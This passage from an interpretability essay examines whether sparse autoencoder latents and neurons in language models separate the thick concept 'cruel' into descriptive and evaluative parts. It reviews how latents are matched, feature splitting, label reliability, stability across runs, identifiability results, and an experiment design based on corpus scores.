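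The form of the labels also matters. AlignSAE gives each example one label, and training raises the activation of the matching latent while lowering that of the other reserved latents. If the labels included both cruelty and badness, training on a passage labelled "cruel" would suppress the badness latent, so the training objective itself would produce absorption. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) instead treats each input as a combination of predefined concepts, and demonstrates this on prompts for an image generator. A researcher using this approach could label a passage as involving both suffering and badness.

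Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, specify the dictionary's structure by hand. They break a sentence into pairs of roles and contents, such as the role of object filled by "chef", and build a dictionary from these pairs. It performed about as well as a trained SAE, although all their example sentences had the same simple form. Roles of this kind could distinguish the badness of a cruel act from the badness of its result, as Elstein and Hurka's analysis requires. But if a dictionary built by hand performs as well as a trained one, good performance is weak evidence that either matches how the model organises its representations.

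### Does every objective build in an answer?

One can extend this objection to the unsupervised designs, though it is weaker against Matryoshka SAEs. A Tree SAE will put cruelty under one parent whether or not the model does, and a Matryoshka SAE favours general latents. But suppose a model had a direction for each vice, all of equal length and at right angles, and no passage involved more than one vice. If the vices were equally common, a general latent would reconstruct passages no better than a latent for a single vice. The Matryoshka objective would not create a badness latent in this case, but it would favour one if the vices shared any direction, even if that direction came from an association with angry language.

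Reconstruction quality does little to help choose between the designs. Shen and colleagues took a fully trained SAE and once moved the shares that child latents had absorbed back to their parent latents. One measure of absorption fell from 42% to 28%, while the proportion of variance explained changed by only 0.00004. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the activations almost equally well but differ in whether a general latent is active.

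The standard objective also builds in an answer. Its pressure for sparsity, which Chanin and colleagues blame for absorption, is an assumption about how to divide up activations. Muchane and colleagues cite work arguing that every SAE design carries assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. A standard SAE is a special case of a Matryoshka SAE, with one dictionary instead of five. Training one means choosing the setting that most favours a single latent for cruelty when suffering and badness usually occur together.

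## When do two features stand for the same concept?

A researcher who says that a cruelty latent has split as the dictionary grew must first decide which latents in the larger dictionary correspond to it. Two latents might count as the same if they have similar decoder directions, activate on the same inputs, have the same effect on the model's output, or are given the same label by people. A pair of latents can fully meet one of these criteria and entirely fail another, and none of the criteria is quite what philosophers mean by having the same concept.

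### Four ways to match latents

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, give formulas for direction, activation and effect. For latents j and k, with decoder directions d of length one and activities h:

direction = d_j · d_k

activation = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²])

effect = E[e_j · e_k] / √(E[‖e_j‖²] E[‖e_k‖²])

Here E is an average over inputs, and e_j is the change in the model's output on one input when a researcher removes latent j's contribution. The direction measure needs no text, and Leask and colleagues used it for stitching. The activation measure is 0 if the latents are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. The effect measure ranges from −1, for opposite effects, to 1.

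To compare two latents by their labels, researchers usually show another language model the passages on which each latent is most active, ask it to describe each latent, and then compare the descriptions. There is no formula for this comparison.

The invented pairs below show how two features can meet one of these criteria and fail another. As in the earlier worked example, d is a direction for inflicting suffering and v is a direction for badness, at right angles to d.

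| Pair of latents | Direction | Activation | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty to animals and cruel punishments, both d + v | 1 | 0 | 0 | Different |
| Inflicting suffering (d) and cruelty (d + v) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | Same |
| Cruelty deplored (d + 0.3v) and cruelty relished (d − 0.3v) | 0.83 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Perhaps the same |
| Inflicting suffering (d) and badness (v), on cruel passages only | 0 | 1 | 1 | Same |

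The animal and punishment latents write the same direction but are never active on the same passage. The effect measure compares their effects passage by passage, so it is also zero, even though both have the same effect when active.

In the second row, one dictionary has a purely descriptive latent and the other has a latent that fuses description and evaluation. If suffering never occurs without badness in the text, both latents are active on the same passages. Activation therefore can't distinguish a description of cruelty from the thick concept, and a person reading those passages will probably label both latents "cruelty".

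Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with nearly the same direction can have opposite effects, and the third row applies this result. Both latents in that row mostly write suffering and differ only in a small amount of valence. But if the output is a choice between "disgraceful" and "splendid", and only valence affects that choice, the latents' effects on it depend entirely on their valence.

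The last row compares description and valence, the two components a separabilist hopes to find. If both make the same condemning words more likely, they look like a single feature on passages about cruelty. Adding equal numbers of passages about fraud and about innocent pain lowers both the activation and the effect measure to 0.5. The choice of test passages can therefore determine whether description and valence count as one feature or two.

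If the output responds in the same linear way on every input, the effect column equals activation multiplied by the similarity of the two directions after the rest of the model transforms them. Latents that are seldom active together therefore can't score highly on effect, whatever their directions.

### Do the criteria disagree in real dictionaries?

Latents with similar directions often have similar effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, a 2026 paper on choosing latents for steering, found that latents close in direction to a probe for a given behaviour tended to steer the model about equally well.

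A latent's direction is a less dependable guide to when it activates. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a tiny artificial model with known features. Each SAE had latents that matched 22 of these features in direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE. Bal also looked for 83 concepts in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

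One cause Bal identified is that researchers often ignore the sign of the cosine, so a latent that points in exactly the opposite direction counts as a perfect match. This matters for valence because, if a model stored good and bad as opposite ends of one axis, the method could match badness to a latent for goodness, which would not activate on any cruel act. Steering might not reveal the mistake. Bal found that such latents could still steer the model towards the feature they never detected, if the researcher used the right sign.

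A match can also be one-sided. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs trained from different random starting values. Their method weights each latent by its activity and assigns the weight in one dictionary to similar latents in the other. In a small model of children's stories, two latents, one from each SAE, both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. Similarly, a cruelty latent might correspond almost entirely to a harm latent that also covers much else.

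### Detecting a description and writing a condemnation

A latent can respond to one thing in the input and promote something else in the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examines the encoder and decoder directions separately, without using any text. It compares the encoder direction with the model's input token vectors to see which tokens would activate the latent, and the decoder direction with the model's output token vectors to see which tokens the latent makes more likely.

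In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the early layers responded to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The share of latents that promoted a coherent group of output tokens rose from near zero to more than half in the last layer. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output, the two shares followed similar patterns. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a latent with a coherent output group changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable latent did.

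Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the same gap with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction favours most:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent which are also on this list.
- The output score measures how likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes when the researcher strongly activates the latent after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

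Among latents sampled from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Forcing it to be active made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, which made "hair" much more likely, had an output score of 0.81 but an input score of zero. Using only latents with high output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

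A latent might be active on a passage about a man whipping a chained dog and make words such as "monster" and "disgusting" more likely. Its input score would be low and its output score high. One might conclude that the dictionary has put the description in the encoder and the evaluation in the decoder.

It would be a mistake to call this component separation, which requires two latents. The dictionary still has only one, and it can't represent the description without also pushing the output towards condemnation. The imagined latent resembles a thick concept as Williams describes it, because the world determines when it applies and it influences what follows. Separabilists and inseparabilists both expect this connection, but they disagree about whether the concept has separate descriptive and evaluative parts.

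A latent's effect on the output doesn't show that the latent itself is evaluative. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so its decoder mostly reproduces what was already in them, and Liu and Deng note that the encoder and decoder directions of Gemma 2 latents are closely aligned. The condemnation may come from later layers of the language model. If those layers have learned that people usually condemn those who cause suffering, a purely descriptive latent for suffering would also make "monster" more likely.

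A cruelty latent might also score poorly on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, as latents in the middle layers of the Gemma models tended to. Liu and Deng found that some latents mainly affect the next layer's attention pattern, a role that a list of tokens would not reveal.

### Extension, inferential role and cognitive significance

The simplest philosophical criterion is that two concepts are the same if they have the same extension, meaning that they apply to the same things. For features, the closest equivalent is comparing which inputs activate them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* and define a concept as a set of inputs, because researchers interpret features from examples. But this definition cannot distinguish the concept of cruelty from the concept expressed by Hare's neutral word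 for the same acts.

The inputs that activate a feature are also only a rough substitute for a concept's extension. The extension of "cruel" consists of cruel acts, but a cruelty latent may well be active on the sentence "That wasn't cruel at all".

Inferential role is a finer criterion, covering what leads someone to apply a concept and what they conclude from it. Hare's neutral word would have a different inferential role from "cruel", because calling an act by the neutral word would not imply that the act was bad. The effect measure captures only part of this, because it measures changes in the probability of the next word rather than a whole pattern of reasoning.

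Cognitive significance distinguishes concepts even more finely. In Gottlob Frege's example, someone can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Someone might similarly accept that an act willingly caused suffering and still wonder whether it was cruel. That would show that the two concepts differ in cognitive significance, but not that cruelty consists of the description plus something else. None of the four criteria for latents directly tests for a difference in cognitive significance. To test for one, a researcher would have to compare how the model treats whole statements that contain each concept.

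Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two main ideas in theories of what a mental state represents: information, or what the state correlates with in the world, and use, or what the state brings about in later processing and behaviour. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for these but often leaves their content partly undetermined, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both. The concept of cruelty also seems to need both, which is a reason to compare latents by both their activations and their effects.

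A latent that passes every test might still not stand for a concept. Chalmers discusses a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. A system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the latent might instead represent a trait or a way of behaving. Likewise, a latent that is active when a model writes a cruel joke could reflect a way of writing, even if the model does not represent the joke as cruel.

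Chalmers adds that some features may correspond to propositions or attitudes instead of concepts. A latent for negative valence could represent the concept of badness, the proposition that this particular act is bad, or an attitude of disapproval. Stevenson would expect an attitude, while a moral realist would expect a concept or a proposition. Knowing which concepts are active would not settle which of these the latent represents, since, as Chalmers points out, "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

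### A definition that fits only subtype splits

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also give a formal definition of feature splitting. Let θ be the set of inputs on which the original latent is active, and let θ₁ to θ_r be the corresponding sets for the new latents. The original latent has split if

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θ_r, with θ_i ∩ θ_j ≈ ∅ whenever i ≠ j

Between them, the new latents activate on the same inputs as the old one, and hardly any input activates more than one of them. This pattern fits a subtype split well.

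Component separation fails both conditions. Suppose a collection of 100 passages has 40 about cruel acts, 40 about other bad acts and 20 about innocent pain. A cruelty latent is active on 40 of them. If a larger dictionary replaces it with separate latents for suffering and badness, the suffering latent is active on 60 passages and the badness latent on 80. Together they cover all 100 passages instead of 40, and they overlap on 40 passages instead of none. The relation between the latents is an intersection:

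θ_cruel ≈ θ_suffering ∩ θ_bad

A study that counted splits with the union definition would therefore miss every case of component separation.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues use another term, "feature family", for latents that are sometimes all active together. The suffering and badness latents would qualify, but so would the cruelty and insect latents, because both are active on the passage about the boy and the fly. Comparing the passages that activate both suffering and badness with those that activate cruelty is more informative but still imperfect. The overcharging dentist would activate both the suffering and badness latents without being cruel, but separabilists exclude that case too, so a poor match would not refute them.

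A good match would not prove separabilism either, because intersections can pick out a recognisable group for many reasons. In Gemma 2 2B, the intersection of a latent for forms of "add" with one for sorting verbs covered "add", "insert" and "delete". Simple rules described about 31% of the intersections well. Others had no apparent meaning, even though their latents were active together far more often than they would be by chance.

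### How reliable are the labels?

Any claim that cruelty has split into a "suffering" latent and a "badness" latent depends on those labels being accurate. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested a case where they knew the right answer. In 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they looked for the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter. The latent's tokens closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". One rule for this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. A label such as "cruelty" could similarly succeed on test passages and fail on ordinary text.

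Labels for broad concepts may be the least reliable. In artificial data with overlapping groups, Zhang, Lin and colleagues labelled each combination of latents with the group it matched best. When a group's combination also covered the whole of another group, the label was wrong at least 80% of the time and usually named the other group. The label was wrong less than 5% of the time for groups that were covered in this way but did not cover another group themselves. If the same happens in language models, a researcher could easily mislabel a latent for general badness as one for cruelty or dishonesty.

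Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether small changes to a prompt could mislead someone who relied on latents' labels. Changing one deliberately chosen token was often enough to turn off strongly active latents, including some with clear and consistent labels. Yet simple classifiers trained on the language model's activations could still detect properties of the prompt such as harmfulness or positive sentiment, and the share of cases they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped representing what the label names. The study supports this conclusion only indirectly, because its classifiers were trained to detect a general property of the prompt rather than the specific concept on each label.

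Ordinary rewording had a milder effect. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active latents, but it did not switch on or off any of the individual latents that Li and colleagues had selected. So if replacing "cruel" with "harsh" activated different latents, the cause might be the change of wording rather than a difference in evaluation.

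## Is any dictionary size or any basis privileged?

There is no strong reason to treat any dictionary size as the right one. There is more reason to privilege a model's neurons than any SAE's latents, because the model computes with its neurons, but even that would not settle whether cruelty divides into a description and an evaluation. The cruelty latents that an SAE learns depend on its width, sparsity penalty and design, so it matters whether any one decomposition is more trustworthy than the rest. It might be more trustworthy because dictionaries converge on it as they grow, every training run finds it, a theorem guarantees it, the model computes with it, or it is the most useful.

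### Do growing dictionaries settle down?

Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries makes it unlikely that latents stop changing above some dictionary size, which would have made that size a natural choice. With the standard loss and no limit on width, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own latent. Suppose two latents with different directions are both active on a passage. A single new latent that points in the direction of the passage's activation can reconstruct it equally well. Its value will be lower than the sum of the other two, just as a straight path is shorter than one with a corner, so the sparsity penalty falls.

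The fused cruelty latent in the worked example reduced the penalty in this way, and a wide enough dictionary can reduce it further with more fused latents. Suppose the model represents a milder cruel act as d + ½v, with the same suffering but half the badness. Separate latents for d and v would incur a penalty of 1.5λ, while a single latent for this exact mixture would incur about 1.12λ. The dictionary would end up with a latent for every ratio of suffering to badness in the training text.

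Two things limit the number of latents. Activations on the same ray from the SAE's constant term b can share a latent, which represents them all by varying its value. Activations very close to b need no latent, because the penalty for using one would exceed the gain in accuracy. When λ is small, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points forming a two-dimensional cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm.

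Activations from a language model are unlikely to fall on so few rays. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, so the limit could require billions of latents. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. In a sense, growing dictionaries converge on something close to an index of the training text, which would need new entries whenever the text grew. The result assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on total activity. The pressure should be weaker in a TopK SAE, because its training objective doesn't reward using fewer than k latents.

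Splitting can also lower a dictionary's loss when the data have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions, and so only two features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight Makelov and colleagues tried up to about 7. Dozens of cruelty latents in a large dictionary would therefore not be enough to show that the model distinguishes dozens of kinds of cruelty.

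The sparse-parity experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* seems to point the other way. The researchers trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks, each requiring the network to tell whether four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden activations. The feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty weight was 0.1 or more, but it was still rising at the largest size when the weight was 0.01. The researchers attribute the plateau to the structure of the network and the continued growth to arbitrary subdivision.

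However, their feature count is not the number of latents. It is the exponential of an entropy:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

where p_i is latent i's share of the total activity. Frequent and strong latents therefore count for more than rare and weak ones. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but F was only 5,600.

This makes F a poor measure of what happens to a rare concept. If a latent with a share s of the activity splits into k equally active subtypes, F grows by a factor of k^s. Splitting a cruelty latent with a thousandth of the activity into ten such subtypes would raise F by only 0.23%. The curve could look flat even if every latent for a moral term split repeatedly.

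The plateau is also compatible with Dorrell's result, because a task with so few bits produces a limited number of different activations and therefore a limited number of rays. The height of the plateau still depends on the SAE, so the researchers recommend comparing networks under identical settings instead of trusting the absolute count. They could call a penalty of 0.1 adequate because they knew roughly how many features the task needed, which nobody knows for a language model.

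Reconstruction error doesn't single out a width either. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708w^(−0.317), where w is the width. By this formula, about 31% is unexplained at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million. The curve flattens gradually, with no bend that would give a researcher reason to stop there.

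### Do separate training runs agree?

SAE training usually starts from random weights, so two SAEs of the same width can learn different latents from the same activations. If every run found the same latents, they would at least not depend on the initial weights.

As a control for their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random seeds. According to Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This agreement is substantial, but the threshold is too loose to distinguish cruelty from its descriptive component. In the worked example, the fused direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the purely descriptive one, so a "cruelty" latent in one run would count as a counterpart of an "inflicting suffering" latent in another.

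Shi and colleagues also review a study by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The latents that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstructing activations and predicting text. The others had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms. But these latents were concentrated in subspaces that did reappear, so different runs found the same small set of dimensions but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity among several bases for the same information.

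The same could happen with cruelty. One run might learn d and v, while another learned v and the fused direction. Both pairs span the same plane, so both runs would suggest that the model uses that plane. But cruelty would be the sum of two directions in the first run and a single direction in the second, so the runs would give different answers to whether it divides into description and evaluation. Comparing subspaces instead of latents makes the runs look more consistent only because it ignores this difference.

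Runs can also agree because of how researchers set up the comparison. According to Shi and colleagues, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that archetypal SAEs, which have a reputation for stability, agreed across runs because every run started from the same dictionary. When the starting points were independent, the design had no advantage.

The training objective also matters, because the SAE features most relevant to the model can be less consistent between runs. Braun and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve its output. At one site, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance, even though changing the activation along this direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An end-to-end SAE used two latents for it. Purely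 end-to-end SAEs therefore seem closer to what the model uses, but their features varied between seeds, while those of ordinary SAEs were stable. A variant trained to preserve both the output and the activations of later layers was also stable.

Even perfect agreement between runs would not show that the latents match the model's features. If fusing description and valence into one cruelty latent lowers the loss, every run may learn a fused latent, even if the model stores the two separately.

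### Can a theorem guarantee the true features?

A decomposition is identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions allow only one answer. An identifiability theorem would be the strongest reason to trust a dictionary, because it would rule out equally good alternatives. Most such theorems show that if a particular process generated the data, training recovers the components that produced them.

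Dorrell summarises two recent results of this kind for SAEs. Cui and colleagues (2026) proved that SAEs recover extremely sparse features whose directions are all at least 90 degrees apart. Tang and colleagues (2025) proved that only the true features minimise an approximation to the SAE loss that is valid when features are sparse enough.

The condition on angles is restrictive. A space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n directions if every pair must be at least 90 degrees apart. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so at most 1,536 features could meet the condition. The theorem would therefore cover only mild superposition.

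Thick concepts make the assumptions about sparsity and angles harder to satisfy together. Suppose the model represents cruelty as a combination of a description d and a valence v at right angles. This meets the condition on angles, but the two features occur together in most passages about cruelty, even if such passages are rare, and sparsity helps most when features occur separately. Now suppose the model instead has one feature for each vice, and few passages involve more than one vice. If the directions for cruelty and dishonesty share a badness component and are otherwise at right angles, their dot product is positive and the condition on angles fails. Both assumptions are easiest to meet if the vices share no badness, but then there is no shared valence to separate.

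Dorrell's own conditions need no such assumptions, but they can only rule out a dictionary. For example, mutually exclusive features pass whatever the angles between them, as long as each is active on less than half of the data. A dictionary with one latent per vice would pass this test if each passage involved at most one vice, even if the model built every vice by adding the same badness to a different description.

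Peng and colleagues' theorem suits cruelty better because it allows features to occur together. But it applies only to a sufficiently good dictionary, and Plascencia's experiments suggest that training may not find one. So the existing theorems give conditions that a language model would have to meet for an SAE to find its features, and nobody has shown that models meet them for moral terms.

### Are neurons the model's own units?

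Researchers choose the width of an SAE, but a trained model has a fixed number of neurons. These neurons are in each layer's MLP block, which applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Rotating the neuron axes would therefore change what the block computes, and interpretability researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, has no comparable axes, and many SAEs decompose activations from it.

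The best evidence that neurons are also convenient units comes from Arora and colleagues, who looked for the smallest part of Llama 3.1 8B that could make verbs agree with their subjects. In one task, the model had to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The researchers scored each neuron's influence on this choice, set all but the highest-scoring neurons to their average values, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also did the reverse, setting only the highest-scoring neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

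About 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, so these circuits were as sparse as ones built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons used the outputs of the MLP blocks, where each number mixes contributions from many neurons, and this is partly why they favoured SAEs. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the circuits about a hundred times smaller, and a better method for scoring influence removed the remaining difference.

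Even when neurons and SAE features are equally sparse, Arora and colleagues prefer neurons because an SAE only approximates the model and leaves an error that researchers can't interpret, which using neurons avoids. But the paper's two main examples are much simpler than judging whether an act is cruel. One is subject-verb agreement, a narrow grammatical task with one right answer. In the other, the model finds the capital of the state that contains a given city.

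Tigges and colleagues add that, given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage or whether the passage was random text. This is more convincing than finding a theme in the passages that activate a unit most strongly. Shi and colleagues cite an older test of that approach, which showed that random directions can look meaningful too. Annotators studying sentence embeddings from the language model BERT found patterns for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere.

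### Would a privileged neuron basis settle how cruelty divides?

Using neurons as the units would remove one source of arbitrariness, because researchers studying a trained model don't choose how many neurons it has. Suppose neurons are the right units, and one of them is active on cruel acts and makes condemning words more likely. Someone counting its jobs would probably count one. Cammarata says that the estimate of how many neurons have one main job depends on what one views as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make a similar point about what counts as a single concept. Separabilists and inseparabilists disagree about whether the description and condemnation in cruelty count as one thing. Counting them as one job cannot settle that disagreement, because it already groups the two together.

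Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely contribute two concepts at once has the same limitation. They counted only cases where the concepts were unrelated, and causing suffering is related to being bad. Their figure of 1% or less could therefore be correct whether or not cruelty has separable parts.

Cruelty also might not have a neuron of its own. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Cruelty could similarly be spread over neurons for injury, malice, helplessness and disgust. In another of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is simpler than either topic. Another neuron might likewise add "monster" in passages about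 cruelty and in passages about horror films, without being specific to either.

Where researchers look in the model may also matter. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If Linsefors is right, a cruelty direction in the residual stream might be the sum of several neurons' outputs, even though features don't overlap in the neurons themselves. Researchers would then still face the question of how to divide that direction.

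For neurons, model size plays a role similar to dictionary size. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while in the larger ones separate neurons covered specific cars, which resembles a subtype split. If moral terms behaved the same way, a small language model might have one neuron for cruelty and a large one several neurons for kinds of cruelty, each as thick as the original. How cruelty divides into neurons would then be definite within each model but differ between models.

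The counts by inneratom-ai show a related trend in language models, where larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but more neurons in total. So although neurons can give small circuits for a particular task, an ordinary passage about a cruel act would involve thousands of neurons, and researchers would still need to group the ones that matter for cruelty.

Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations by the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use the result. This is more promising here than counting the jobs a neuron does. If a cruelty neuron's output always went to the same later neurons, whether the text expressed disapproval or enjoyment of the act, that would suggest a different structure than if the later neurons changed with the attitude expressed. Either result would be evidence about how the model uses the concept of cruelty,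 which knowing the right units would not provide.

### Choosing the width for the task

On the pragmatic view, no dictionary width is correct in itself, and researchers should choose the one that works best for their task. Leask and colleagues recommend this approach, and Shi and colleagues give further evidence for it. In models that play board games, wider dictionaries represented the state of the board better when measured against labels, but measures without labels did not distinguish them from narrower ones. Width also involves a trade-off between absorption in wide dictionaries and hedging in narrow ones, so no single score could rank the widths for every purpose.

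The same applies to the choice between SAEs, neurons and other methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons could steer a model about as well as methods that require training. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues in which five supervised methods outperformed SAE latents at detection across 500 concepts.

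Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team has since shifted its focus to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

Different tasks would favour different divisions of cruelty. A moderator who wants to find cruel messages needs only one detector, and a supervised classifier would probably work better than any latent. A novelist who wants a model to describe a cruel character without moralising would benefit from separate controls for description and condemnation.

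The objection is that, on this view, whether something counts as one feature or two depends on people's interests. If cruelty is one feature for the moderator and two for the novelist, the question of whether it divides has no answer until someone specifies a purpose. Neither side of the philosophical dispute would accept that. Hare thought "cruel" had a separable description because of what the word means, and he would have thought so even if nobody had any use for the description alone.

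A pragmatist can reply that interests decide only which question to ask. Whether the novelist can have separate controls depends on the model, not on what the novelist wants. Perhaps no adjustment will remove the condemnation without also changing which acts the model describes as cruel. This reply seems right, but it concedes that usefulness does not pick out a privileged dictionary. The answer depends on which changes can be made to the model, and researchers could test that with latents, neurons or any other direction.

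### Is stable structure privileged enough?

A more moderate position is to stop looking for one correct dictionary and trust whatever appears at many widths, from many seeds and with different methods, because it is less likely to be an artifact of any one width, seed or method. Most directions in Peng and colleagues' medium-sized dictionaries reappeared in every larger one, and the latents that reappeared in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs carried most of the useful information.

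But the methods have to differ in their assumptions. All standard SAEs are trained for sparsity, so a distortion this causes, such as absorption, will appear at many widths and from many seeds. Agreement between a standard SAE, a Matryoshka SAE and the model's neurons would be better evidence, because their assumptions differ more. Even then, one should compare the units themselves. Arora and colleagues showed that circuits of neurons and circuits of latents can be equally sparse, but the neurons and latents may still represent different things.

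The worked example gives a clearer test because its model has separate directions for description (d) and valence (v) by construction. If innocent pain is rare in the text, a dictionary with two latents for these features learns v and the fused direction, and one with three can also learn d. Only v and the fused direction appear at both widths, so cruelty would pass the stability test as a unit and the description would fail, even though the description is part of how the model represents cruelty.

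If innocent pain is common instead, the smaller dictionary learns d and v, and both directions remain in the larger one. The description now passes the stability test and the fused unit fails it, although the model is the same and only the text has changed. The direction for badness is stable in both cases, but in the second case its latent is active on cruel acts in the smaller dictionary and inactive on them in the larger one.

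The plane that contains suffering and badness stays the same in every version. A separabilist and an inseparabilist could both accept that a model represents cruelty within such a plane, but they would still disagree about whether the model ever uses the two directions separately when it deals with cruelty. A dictionary can be stable whichever of them is right.

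## What experiment would show whether cruelty separates, and what would each result mean?

The most direct experiment would track the latents for cruelty across dictionaries of several widths, using passages that describe suffering without condemning anyone and passages that condemn someone without describing suffering. If separate latents for the description and the evaluation appeared at every width, that would be good evidence that the model represents cruelty in two parts, because training usually discourages this result. We could conclude much less from a single latent that combined the two. The design below is a proposal, but philosophers have already studied how people use the words it requires.

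### Choosing the words

The experiment needs to compare thick words with thin words, descriptive words, and words like "sunny" and "homeless", which *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* (Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, 2023) calls value-associated. Sunshine is pleasant and homelessness is bad, but people who call someone homeless are not normally expressing disapproval of that person. Sentiment dictionaries, which score words from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), don't capture this difference, and one gives both "sunny" and "honest" a score of 0.76. Without value-associated words, a researcher could mistake a latent that represents unpleasant things for one that represents negative evaluation.

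Reuter and colleagues looked for a better way to identify evaluative words. "Truly honest" sounds more natural than "truly sunny", and they suggested that "truly" and "really" emphasise the evaluation in an adjective. They therefore counted how often 45 adjectives follow these two words in a large collection of American English, and gave each adjective x a score:

score(x) = ½ × (T_x / T_avg + R_x / R_avg)

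T_x is the share of the adjective's uses that follow "truly", R_x is the share that follow "really", and T_avg and R_avg are the averages for all 45 adjectives. Per thousand uses of "cruel", 0.40 follow "truly" and 3.57 follow "really". The averages are 0.84 and 5.60, so the score for "cruel" is 0.56.

| Kind of adjective | Examples and their scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | bad (2.18), good (1.72) | 2.31 |
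| Thick, not moral | disgusting (4.04), funny (1.98) | 1.75 |
| Thick, moral | generous (0.63), cruel (0.56) | 0.99 |
| Value-associated | sunny (0.20), homeless (0.11) | 0.25 |
| Descriptive | narrow (0.14), wooden (0.00) | 0.22 |

Reuter and colleagues then left out two adjectives with extremely high scores and fitted a simple classifier to the rest. Using only the score, it correctly classified 39 of the 43 adjectives (90.7%) as evaluative or non-evaluative. Guessing "evaluative" every time would have been right for 55.8% of them. The word "very" showed no such pattern, which suggests that the scores reflect more than how easily people can intensify an adjective.

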